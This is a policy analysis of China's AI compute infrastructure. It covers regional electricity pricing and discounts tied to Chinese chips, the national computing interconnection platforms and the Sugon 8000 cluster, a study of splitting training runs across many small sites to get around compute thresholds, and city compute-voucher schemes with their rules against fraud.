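A government can also let data centres buy cheaper electricity from other regions without moving. China's southern regional market puts Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan under one set of trading rules. Global Times reports that in May 2026 nine data centres in Guangdong bought 17.45 million kilowatt-hours of green power from Guangxi and Yunnan at about 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That was 0.13 yuan less than similar power from within Guangdong, so they saved about 2.3 million yuan in total. The volume was small, less than a fifth of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

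A dedicated line from a wind or solar farm avoids some of the cost of the public grid. The state-owned generator Huadian has built one in Inner Mongolia, where 360 MW of wind and solar capacity can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year to a computing cluster. This averages about 80 MW, because wind and sunlight are intermittent. A year's supply is enough for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the cluster still needs another source of power on calm nights. Huadian plans another 500 MW of capacity by the end of 2026.

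In Qingyang, 2 GW of wind and solar plants feed the data-centre park through a pooled direct connection. China's energy plan for 2026–2030 also encourages lines shared by several users, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026). Sharing would help smaller data centres that could not afford their own line.

Dedicated supply does little to use up the largest surpluses. Hainan, a prefecture in the inland province of Qinghai, generated 47.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and used only 1.7 billion. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资* that Hainan has registered 17 projects in a new computing park, which together would use about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 2% of what the prefecture generates.

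### Rewards for shifting load

Electricity prices vary by the hour, and a data centre can lower its average bill by delaying work until power is cheap. Guizhou has adjusted its peak and off-peak prices for businesses in general, as GMT8 Press' *Guizhou* (2026) describes. Guangdong lets data centres trade their flexibility directly. On 14 May 2026, a China Unicom site in Shaoguan and China Mobile sites in Guangzhou and Zhanjiang joined the province's short-term market as a "virtual power plant". This is software that bundles adjustable demand and bids it into the market as if it were generation. The sites run more jobs when the price is low and put off non-urgent ones at peak times.

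Global Times credits this approach with a 32.2% year-on-year fall in the average electricity price for computing in Guangdong and with energy use per unit of computing 12% below the national average. Neither figure is good evidence that it works. The article does not compare data centres with other businesses in Guangdong, whose prices may have fallen too, and sites that started trading in mid-May can't account for much of a change over a year. Energy use per unit of computing depends mainly on chips and cooling.

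A trial in Shanghai had a clearer result. *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) reports that the local grid company got 16 data-centre operators, including Alibaba and China Telecom, to cut their peak demand by 97.8 MW within two hours. Li compares this to switching off 140,000 H100s, but that counts only the power used by the chips. With servers and cooling included, the figure is closer to 70,000. Not all of the cut came from computing less. Some operators sent jobs to other regions, and some switched to diesel generators, which relieved the grid but kept the computing running on a dirtier fuel.

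Operators prefer these alternatives to pausing because chips are expensive to leave idle. Suppose an H100 earns $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours, which works out at almost 10 yuan per kilowatt-hour. To break even on a pause, its owner would need a payment of about 9 yuan per kilowatt-hour on top of the 0.78 yuan saved on electricity. Few grids would pay that outside an emergency. A centre with idle chips or a partner elsewhere can delay work much more cheaply. China Information News (2026) reports that in April 2026 the city of Hefei tested moving AI jobs to Huaibei, another city in Anhui, to use power there when demand was low.

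### Discounts for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres if they used Chinese chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reports that data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing had banned certain NVIDIA chips that September. Technology companies then complained to regulators that the Chinese replacements used more electricity.

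The Financial Times attributed its account to "people familiar with the matter", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* notes. Many other outlets repeated the report without confirming it independently.

The reported prices are also hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that the support lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan. If that is half the normal price, data centres in these provinces would otherwise pay about 0.8 yuan, as much as in Beijing. Yet China Mobile's manager in Qingyang attributes a price of 0.398 yuan to local wind and solar power and mentions no condition about chips. Either most recipients received a discount of less than half, or some of the low prices that data centres in western China quote already include it.

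Provincial measures announced in 2026 favour Chinese chips in other ways. That August, six Inner Mongolian agencies promised land, green power and energy quotas to companies that build very large AI centres with Chinese hardware. A summary by the financial news agency Cailianshe lists no price discount. Guizhou offers new AI centres up to 30% of the cost of Chinese AI chips, according to cnyes' *國家出手 中國補貼國產AI晶片 最高補助30%*. The province has also extended its computing vouchers to cover adapting software to Chinese hardware, Guizhou Daily (2026) reports.

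Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, now sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI. Lian (2026) lists vouchers and data projects among the uses but no power subsidy. The fund could not cover large discounts anyway, since halving a price of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for one 100 MW data centre would cost about 145 million yuan a year.

The discount is plausible, since the provinces had a reason to offer it and the companies to ask for it. Officials may have agreed terms with individual companies without publishing a tariff. But no public document confirms the size of the discount, who received it or whether it continued into 2026.

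### How large a discount cancels the penalty

Chinese chips use more electricity partly because of how their makers compensate for slower processors. Huawei connects more processors into one system, which raises both total speed and power consumption (Trivium China, *China subsidizes power for AI data centers*, 2025).

Press accounts put the Chinese chips' energy penalty at 30–50% compared with NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with American export rules, but they disagree about what the percentage measures. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres used 30–50% more power after the ban. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* (2025) reports that the chips are 30–50% less efficient, meaning they do less work per kilowatt-hour. The second claim is considerably worse for the Chinese chips, because a chip that is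 50% less efficient needs twice the electricity for the same job.

If a chip needs *e* times as much electricity as the H20 for the same work, a discount of 1 − 1/*e* on its electricity price makes the two bills equal.

| Claim about the Chinese chip | Electricity for the same work (H20 = 100) | Break-even discount | Bill after a 50% discount (H20 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 30% more energy | 130 | 23% | 65 |
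| Uses 50% more energy | 150 | 33% | 75 |
| Does 30% less work per kWh | 143 | 30% | 71 |
| Does 50% less work per kWh | 200 | 50% | 100 |

A 50% price cut therefore at least cancels the penalty in all four cases. In three of them, the user of Chinese chips pays less for electricity than a competitor running H20s on full-price electricity.

NVIDIA reduced the H20's arithmetic speed far more than its memory speed, which makes it better at running models than at training them. A chip that loses to the H20 in producing chatbot replies could therefore do relatively better in training. Tom's Hardware points out that the gap with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, would be wider.

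A per-kilowatt-hour discount also gives the largest subsidy to the centres with the least efficient chips. It weakens the incentive to improve cooling too, since each kilowatt-hour saved cuts the operator's bill by only half as much.

### What cheap power is worth to a training run

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours and 97 GWh of electricity. That electricity costs 76 million yuan at 0.78 yuan per kWh, the middle of Zhang Jianxue's range for the east, and 32 million yuan at 0.33 yuan per kWh in Inner Mongolia. Moving the run west saves 44 million yuan, or about $6 million.

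Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million, which normally includes electricity. The saving on electricity is less than 5% of that rent. It falls to as little as $2 million with the smaller gaps in the table of regional prices, and rises to about $19 million with Fortune's larger gap. A developer that can get the chips would be unlikely to cancel a large run because it had to pay eastern prices.

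This seems to conflict with an estimate from the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, that electricity makes up 50–60% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs cover only recurring expenses, such as power, staff and maintenance, and exclude the purchase of chips, which is the largest cost of an AI data centre. Electricity is the main expense for a company that leases out space for other people's servers, because it may never buy the chips itself.

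A project in Qinghai can be used to estimate electricity's share of capital and operating costs combined. Xingtu, a company that trains large models for customers, is investing 700 million yuan in 4,590 PFLOPS of computing in the Hainan prefecture park. If that capacity is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the investment is about 150,000 yuan ($22,000) per H100 equivalent, or 30,000 yuan a year over five years. Running an H100 all year takes about 12,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs 9,600 yuan in the east. If electricity makes up 55% of operating costs, those costs total about 17,000 yuan a year, and electricity is 20% of the full annual cost of 47,000 yuan. At Inner Mongolian prices, electricity's share is about 10%.

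Cheap power therefore matters more to a company that owns its chips and keeps them busy than to one that rents them. Renting a chip at $2 an hour costs about 120,000 yuan a year, and that rent also has to cover idle time, financing and the owner's profit.

Xingtu's general manager, Zhao Yizu, estimates that the company will spend about 30% less on electricity each year than it would inland or on the coast. If its chips were as efficient as H100s and it paid 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it would save about 8 million yuan a year on an investment of 700 million.

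Subsidies for buying chips are a stronger incentive than electricity discounts. If chips account for two-thirds of the cost of a project like Xingtu's, Guizhou's 30% subsidy would be worth about 30,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. Halving an electricity price of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save about 10,000 yuan over five years, or 20,000 if the Chinese chips needed twice the electricity.

A few per cent off the total cost can still decide between two otherwise similar sites, and the saving recurs every year the data centre operates. At a gap of 0.45 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site would save about 4 billion yuan a year. For inference, an industry insider told Global Times that a kilowatt-hour produces about 1.67 million output tokens. At that rate, moving from the east to Inner Mongolia saves 0.27 yuan per million tokens, which matters to a company that competes on price and serves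 trillions of tokens.

Cheap power has not made up for China's shortage of advanced chips. Chinese industrial users pay on average 30% less for electricity than American ones, according to Bank of America figures in The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. But China has been slower than the United States to build data centres and bring computing capacity online.

### Price policy in other countries

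In November 2025 the British government announced that data centres in AI Growth Zones would pay less for electricity from April 2027 if they helped to relieve congestion on the grid. The discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in north-east England. Scotland often generates more wind power than the lines to the south can carry, so the system operator pays wind farms there to shut down and gas plants elsewhere to start up. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use some of the surplus, and the government argues that the savings on these payments justify the discount.

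A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost £2.3 million less at the full Scottish rate. That is about half of what a developer would save by moving the same run from eastern China to Inner Mongolia.

American policy has moved towards making data centres cover the costs they impose. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms requiring new data centres above 25 MW in the service area of the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A law Oregon passed the same year puts data centres and other users above 20 MW in a separate customer class, so that regulators can charge them for the grid investment they require.

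Such terms also discourage speculative applications. AEP Ohio said that data centres' requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the new rules. Like discounts, and for the same reason, these terms are unlikely to affect whether a serious developer trains a model.

Customer class alone can greatly change the price of electricity. In Vietnam, some local power companies put data centres on the commercial tariff while the national government was promoting data centres as strategic infrastructure. The operators Viettel and CMC complained, and companies' bills showed electricity costs rising by more than 50%, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc giảm giá điện để phát triển tâm dữ liệu*.

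### Bidding wars, shifted costs and false claims

When provinces compete on price, much of the subsidy goes to moving data centres around the country. If Gansu cuts its price and Guizhou matches it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both have less money. The Standard describes local governments competing with energy subsidies and cash for large projects. Cities outside the eight hubs are competing too. China Information News reports electricity rewards in Jiujiang and price concessions in Xiamen. According to VietNamNet, Shaanxi has no official hub district but has built 22 large data centres with the help of cheap power and subsidies. President Xi Jinping has warned local governments against all rushing into AI and computing, since not every place is suited to them.

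If a provincial budget funds the discount, taxpayers pay for it, and the amount is at least visible. If the discount comes through lower grid charges, the grid company has to recover its costs from other customers or accept a loss. Chinese households have some protection because the state regulates residential prices, so other businesses are more likely to bear the cost.

Data centres can raise other customers' bills even when they get no discount. PJM, which runs the wholesale power market for 13 American states and Washington, DC, buys generating capacity in advance. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's capacity, which utilities pass on to households and businesses. Britain's scheme could also raise other customers' bills if the discounts exceed the savings on the grid.

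A discount tied to Chinese chips gives operators a reason to misreport what they have installed. An electricity meter records only consumption, so an operator with Chinese and foreign chips behind one meter could claim the lower price for all of them. It could also buy enough Chinese accelerators to qualify, leave them mostly idle and train on NVIDIA chips. Neither practice is documented, but the design leaves room for both. Officials could reduce the risk by requiring a separate meter for each hall and checking serial numbers and purchase records, but to find idle Chinese chips they would also need to know which machines were in use.

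## Linking scattered clusters into a shared network

Telecoms carriers, cloud companies, universities and local governments run AI clusters in China, often with different chips and software. A developer in Shanghai may be short of accelerators while a data centre in Gansu has some free. A shared computing network lets users find and rent spare machines without dealing with each owner. It suits firms whose needs are too irregular for a long lease. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal (2026) that few customers other than foundation-model developers use their GPUs more than 20% of the time.

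### How a job finds a machine

The owner first describes its machines in a common format. Under the industry ministry's action plan on interconnection, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), each resource gets a coded identifier that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) compares the identifier to a web address that software looks up to find the machines and a route to them. A gateway connects the owner's system to the network and translates users' requests into a form that system can handle. The design in *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计* (Liu et al., 2026) adds procedures for checking the registered details and authenticating identities.

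A platform then lists the machines, and users pick a product or submit a job for the platform to place. Hubei's platform can match jobs to machines by cost, duration, security, network delay or use of green power. Shenzhen's platform covers more than 130 pools of machines with over 17,000 PFLOPS of AI computing. A start-up from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to train a large model on machines in Guizhou.

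Billing is harder to standardise, because one accelerator can do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as another. Platforms charge by the card-hour (one accelerator for one hour), by the finished task or by the token. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 trillion FLOP per second. An H100 running at its rated speed supplies about 3.2 of these units an hour, which would cost 57 yuan, or roughly $8.50. If renting the chip outright costs $2 an hour, the metered service is cheaper only for customers who would keep the chip busy less than a quarter of the time, which Fang says is true of most customers.

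The data also has to reach the machines. Fang says that renting a 100 Gb/s line between Jinan and Beijing may have cost more than 1 million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000.

An owner that connects to a platform may only share data on its capacity, or may also let the platform control services on its machines. In Sichuan, China Mobile first gave its machines identifiers and installed gateways so that the provincial platform could monitor their capacity and use. It then let the platform open and cancel cloud services on some of the machines. CAICT reports that more than 540 PFLOPS were connected this way, equivalent to about 540 H100s if the figure is in 16-bit arithmetic, and that just over ten customers had ordered online.

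### The interconnection plan and its standards

Under the action plan, the ministry wants a fairly complete system of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms that connect the public computing resources of the country's leading providers. By 2028 it wants standardised connections for nearly all public computing in the country. The plan does not define "public", but a cluster that a company reserves for its own models would presumably not count.

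Officials call the structure "1+M+N", for one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. The national node already exists and issues the identifiers, according to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's economy and telecoms authorities. The ministry has named a first group of 17 provincial-level nodes. *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026) reports that the local branches of the three big telecoms carriers and the grid company will run Guizhou's node. Hebei opened its regional node in September 2026.

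The industry nodes are further behind. In November the ministry chose 38 of 245 consortia to develop them (Zhu and Li, 2026, *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*). The power-grid consortium, led by China Southern Power Grid, aims to finish its node in 2027, so at least part of the 2026 goal will be met late.

The technical committee on data is developing a separate set of standards. In January 2026 it started 12 national projects for the integrated computing network, and in April more than 60 specialists reviewed two drafts, one on pooling AI computing resources and the other on connecting them to the network. The remaining projects cover billing, scheduling, security, monitoring interfaces and how to calculate a data centre's share of green electricity. SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026), from a European body that follows Chinese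 standards, warns that European firms will have to comply to sell in China. However, the Z in the project numbers denotes guidance documents, which are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer insists on them.

### Marketplaces and dispatchers

China has several overlapping national platforms, and different ministries back them.

| Platform and backer | Running now | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| National computing internet service platform (industry ministry) | Issues identifiers; over 100 EFLOPS registered | Most industry nodes |
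| China Computing Platform (industry ministry) | Monitoring across 31 provinces; a marketplace with over 200 providers | Integrated scheduling |
| National supercomputing internet (science ministry) | Remote access to about 250,000 accelerators | A national dispatch system |
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform (National Data Administration) | Monitors 1,450 EFLOPS | Coordinating jobs among selected firms |

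The China Computing Platform's marketplace, which its operators call a supermarket, offers more than 2,000 products. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) describes integrated scheduling as a next step. The supercomputing internet has a larger user base, with over 1.4 million registered users in July 2026, according to AFPBB (2026).

Monitoring has grown much faster than scheduling. At the end of 2025 the National Data Administration's test platform could schedule 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of the country's AI computing at the time, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By August 2026 it was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the June national total, down from the 72% reported earlier in the year, so computing capacity seems to have been built faster than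 it was connected. The figure also supports the view that the national total is measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

None of these platforms is known to have the power to order a company to move its computing jobs. Shanghai invites providers to apply to join its platform, and those that do must report data on their machines. The action plan relies on the market to lead and does not let officials take over private machines. The NDRC said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. More than 20 scheduling bodies, including the supercomputing internet, joined the test platform in August, but each still serves its own customers.

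Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory, says in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) that the first stage of the network, a live national database of computing resources, is about 70% complete. Over the next five years, he expects the network to coordinate jobs within companies or between cooperating firms, but not for the public. Moving jobs between providers without the user noticing could be one or two decades away.

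### Sugon 8000

The supercomputing internet's largest machine, Sugon 8000, stands in a single building in Zhengzhou, Henan. Its builder, Sugon, has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and needs a licence to receive American technology. The site had 60,000 AI processors in April 2026, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). Sugon completed the machine in July and describes it as a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators. That is about 40% of the supercomputing internet's total, based on the count in Wu's *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (2026).

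Sugon had not published full specifications at the July launch, and Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* cautions against treating its cards as equal to NVIDIA's. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that Bu Jingde, an engineer at a national research centre for high-performance computers, told state television that the machine's peak output in one second equals 200 years of calculation by all of humanity. If he meant one calculation per person per second, the peak is roughly 5 × 10^19 operations per second, or 500 trillion per card. That is half the speed of an H100 if he was counting 16-bit operations, and less than half if he was counting 8-bit ones. If they were 16-bit operations, the whole machine running at 40% of its peak would complete 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

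Sugon mostly uses the machine for much smaller jobs. In Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware*, the company says the cluster is near full load with over 6,000 tasks running at once, an average of about 17 accelerators per task. By October, more than 20 applications were running on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). The ten that Sugon presented at a conference that month came from fields such as meteorology, crop breeding and energy exploration. They show that the machine can run some very large simulations, but they are weaker evidence that it can train a frontier language model, because training one would require the accelerators to exchange updates reliably for weeks.

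At the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters in the 10,000-accelerator class, most of them far smaller than Sugon 8000. It has since opened another 10,000-accelerator cluster in the Guangdong hub and begun work on a second 100,000-accelerator system, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026).

### Why linked clusters are not one large cluster

Listing two clusters of 10,000 accelerators on one platform does not make them a single cluster of 20,000. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their updates after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send between the clusters over a 100 Gb/s line.

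The training steps are much shorter. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so a batch of 10 million tokens needs 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak processes the batch in 15 seconds. If two such sites exchanged full updates over a single line, their chips would sit idle more than 90% of the time. Inside Sugon 8000, by contrast, each network port carries 800 Gb/s, and many ports work in parallel.

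A hundred fibre lines would cut the exchange to 1.6 seconds. At the price Fang quotes for Jinan–Beijing, they would cost 20 to 30 million yuan a year, or up to $4.5 million, which is much less than the roughly $140 million it would cost to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Carriers may not have that much spare capacity on a given route, but at this price bandwidth alone seems unlikely to stop a determined developer with two large sites a few hundred kilometres apart. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov concluded in a 2025 study that 23 large data centres, connected by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 GW in total, could train a model together.

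China Telecom and Huawei tested a link of about 100 km and reported a delay of 1.1 milliseconds, close to the time light needs for the round trip. Huawei also claims that its long-distance optical system preserves more than 98% of computing efficiency, though China Securities Journal gives no details of a test. Pengcheng Laboratory plans a 1,000 km optical link between Shenzhen and Guizhou, using fibre with four channels in each strand.

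Differences between the chips also cause problems. If every site must finish a step before the next step can begin, faster sites have to wait for the slowest, and software written for one maker's accelerators may not run on another's. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told the newspaper that scheduling across clusters with different chips was especially difficult. The action plan includes the goal of training models of up to ten trillion weights on mixed clusters of as many as 100,000 accelerators, but sets no date.

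### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can also train together with much less communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, *H*. The sites then average the changes to their copies and start the next round from the same updated weights. With *H* = 50 and 15-second steps, the two sites above would exchange updates after every 12 or 13 minutes of training, and the transfer would take up 18% of their time instead of over 90%. A later version sends the changes in pieces while the chips keep training, which can remove most of that delay.

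The sites can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained over the internet, used 146-fold compression with little loss of quality. At 150-fold compression, the 2-terabyte update shrinks to 13 gigabytes and crosses a 100 Gb/s line in about a second.

Both methods waste some arithmetic, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Two copies may find good but different solutions whose average is worse than either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates these losses with a simulator that multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor:

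η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from infrequent exchange, modelled as 1 − α log₁₀(*H*). For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so *H* = 50 gives 0.91.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates, 0.99 at 150-fold compression.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the dominant loss in most of the runs.
- η_act applies only when one copy is too large for a site and engineers split it over several. Sites then have to compress and send intermediate results as well.

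### How far many small sites could go

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether a developer could avoid regulation by splitting a large run among sites too small to require registration. The simulated developer faces the strictest registration threshold yet proposed, the equivalent of 16 H100s per site. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the line speed in the earlier example, and the run can last up to two years.

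Small sites also limit the size of the model. A developer who can't fit a large model has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. Rahman therefore makes a second adjustment to calculate how large a well-planned run in a single cluster would have to be to produce an equally good model.

| Training compute after efficiency losses (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency (η) | Equivalent well-planned run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
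|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. That would deter a company that was free to do either, but perhaps not one that regulators had forbidden to train openly.

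The finding that the 34 sites could exceed the EU's threshold is fairly strong. A legal threshold normally counts all operations performed, including wasted ones, so at 37% efficiency the sites would perform about 2.7 × 10^25, well over the limit. Rahman's claim that such networks could produce models as capable as the current frontier is much weaker. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model that a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could match, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh on models trained with moderately more data than is efficient, but that network uses 51 times the efficient amount.

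Real experiments are also far smaller than the simulated runs. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extended them to as many as 250 times more copies. The bottom row of the table depends on splitting each copy across several sites, and Rahman says predictions for this method are particularly sensitive. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough fresh data and that every site reports on time. However, better algorithms could make the estimates too low.

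Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks highest among the countermeasures, as very effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. Distributed training needs more chips than training on a single cluster, so a registry that covers most of the world's stock is hard to avoid. But most existing chips lack the features needed to verify their location, and they will remain in use for years.

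Rewards for whistleblowers could work immediately, since a network of hundreds of sites needs many staff, any of whom might report it. They would do little against a government, because another country's programme can't reach its employees. Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections and a registration threshold that counts memory as well as speed. The memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Monitoring internet traffic scores very low, because the volumes are small and encryption hides the content. Rahman also rejects caps on bandwidth, since they would burden everyone else.

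### When a large run would cross sites

A Chinese developer who uses the shared network openly has much better conditions than Rahman's. It could use two or three large sites joined by fast lines instead of hundreds of small ones, so the losses from averaging many copies of the model should be lower. In the simulator, 16 small sites with connections of 1 gigabit per second kept 82% of their efficiency. No one has published a test with sites of 10,000 accelerators, but 80% is a reasonable planning figure for two such sites.

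At that rate there is little reason to split a run of 10^25 FLOP. One cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips finishes it in 29 days and two linked clusters finish it in 18, so the developer would have to coordinate two owners to save 11 days. The network is more useful for finding a single free cluster. It also works well for chatbot queries, rendering, simulations and smaller training runs, because each job fits on one site and only its data and results have to move over the network.

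Linking sites makes more sense for training runs near the size of the largest known ones. If the estimate of Sugon 8000's speed is right, the machine would need about 290 days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly longer than Epoch AI's nine-month limit on useful runs. Two such machines, linked at 80% efficiency, would need about 180 days. The second 100,000-accelerator system could make such a run possible, but Sugon would have to clear thousands of other jobs from the first, and the operators would have to reserve both machines and a very fast line between them for half a year.

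A company that owns several large sites could coordinate a training run across them sooner, since it can reserve its own machines and install the same software everywhere. The shared network would give it little beyond the fibre. On Gao's timetable, cooperating firms might coordinate such a run by about 2031. A developer probably could not assemble one from strangers' clusters on a public marketplace before the mid-2030s.

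## Giving out computing time

A marketplace helps users find idle machines, but many universities and start-ups cannot afford much time on them. Governments can pay part of a user's bill with a compute voucher, offer accelerators at a subsidised hourly price, hold a competition for time on public machines, or reserve a block of chips for national projects.

| Method | Who decides | Whom it favours | How applicants could game it |
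|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | Officials set the terms; the user picks the provider and the job | Firms that can pay the rest of the bill | Renting from a related company, inflating the contract |
| Subsidised hourly price | A tender sets the price; administrators approve requests | Users with short, small jobs | Splitting a large request, relabelling work to get a higher subsidy |
| Competitive call | Reviewers compare proposals | Teams practised at writing proposals | Asking for more chips than they need |
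| Reservation | A ministry and its evaluators | Established developers | Passing off an adapted foreign model as home-grown, tuning a model to the tests |

The last column lists what the rules forbid or the incentives encourage, which is not evidence that such abuses are common.

### Vouchers in Chinese cities

After a meeting in December 2023, China's national planners issued guidance for "East Data, West Computing" that encouraged vouchers for computing time, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. The hubs added to the supply of computing, and vouchers would help smaller companies pay for it. By 2024 at least 17 cities had promised them, usually worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, which cites the Financial Times. American export controls had made the best chips scarce. Yet some new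 data centres were running at only 20–30% load, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*, so vouchers also gave local governments a way to fill them.

The terms now vary widely.

| Scheme | Maximum share of the rent | Most that one user can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, November 2024 | 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 3 million yuan a year (2 million for larger companies) |
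| Shanghai, July 2025 | 30% from the city, up to 100% with district money | No general limit stated |
| Shenzhen, October 2025 | 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan a year |
| Beijing, 2026 | 10% to 50%, by category | 300,000 to 30 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town, first half of 2026 | 30% | 20 million yuan a year |
| Jiangxi, from August 2026 | 20% | 1 million yuan a year |

Shanghai has the largest known budget for compute vouchers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced 600 million yuan of them on 28 July 2025. The city and a district can together cover a young company's whole rent for up to a year, and qualifying firms in designated "AI towns" can receive 1 million yuan of free computing. Tom's Hardware gives Shanghai's maximum subsidy as 80%, but that rate does not appear in the city's measures.

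Shenzhen's voucher scheme has become more generous but covers fewer uses. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) let users spend vouchers on training or on access to existing models. The bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) more than tripled the annual limit but restricted vouchers to training and to inference that tests a newly trained model. It also required applicants to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on computing, which excluded the smallest users.

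Selected AI research institutes in Beijing can receive a hundred times as much in computing vouchers as a company whose only qualification is a newly registered model, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026). Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, has a separate budget of 100 million yuan a year, enough for five companies to receive the maximum, according to the zone's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026).

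Under its *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), Jiangxi lowers the support rate for applicants if approved claims exceed the year's budget. A company signing a rental contract therefore cannot be sure how much support it will get.

Hohhot uses vouchers to attract business to its own data centres. Lian reports that the city sets aside 50 million yuan a year for the vouchers. China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025) gives 500 million, but that would be several times the city's whole computing and AI fund, and a later China Daily article gives 50 million. Firms, universities and research institutes spend the vouchers through a local platform that lists and schedules machines.

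How a city pays affects who can use the scheme. Beijing and Shanghai reimburse users after the work is done, so a start-up must first pay the full rent. In Shenzhen, users deduct the voucher from their bill, and the provider later claims the money from the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau. This is easier for a small company, although it still has to pay at least 40% of the bill. To register with the bureau, providers must have at least 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit computing power, equivalent to about 300 H100s.

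Providers may also capture some of the subsidy by raising their prices when customers have vouchers. They can do this if chips are scarce, but a provider with half-empty data halls has more reason to compete for customers. Beijing requires contract prices to be in line with the market.

### Policing voucher claims

The simplest fraud would be for a company to rent chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collect part of the rent from the city. Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing and Jiangxi all require the provider and user to be unaffiliated. Beijing has the strictest definition, which rules out any direct or indirect shareholding between them, shared directors or executives, and agreements to split revenue. Two companies with no formal ties could still make a private arrangement, which would be harder to find.

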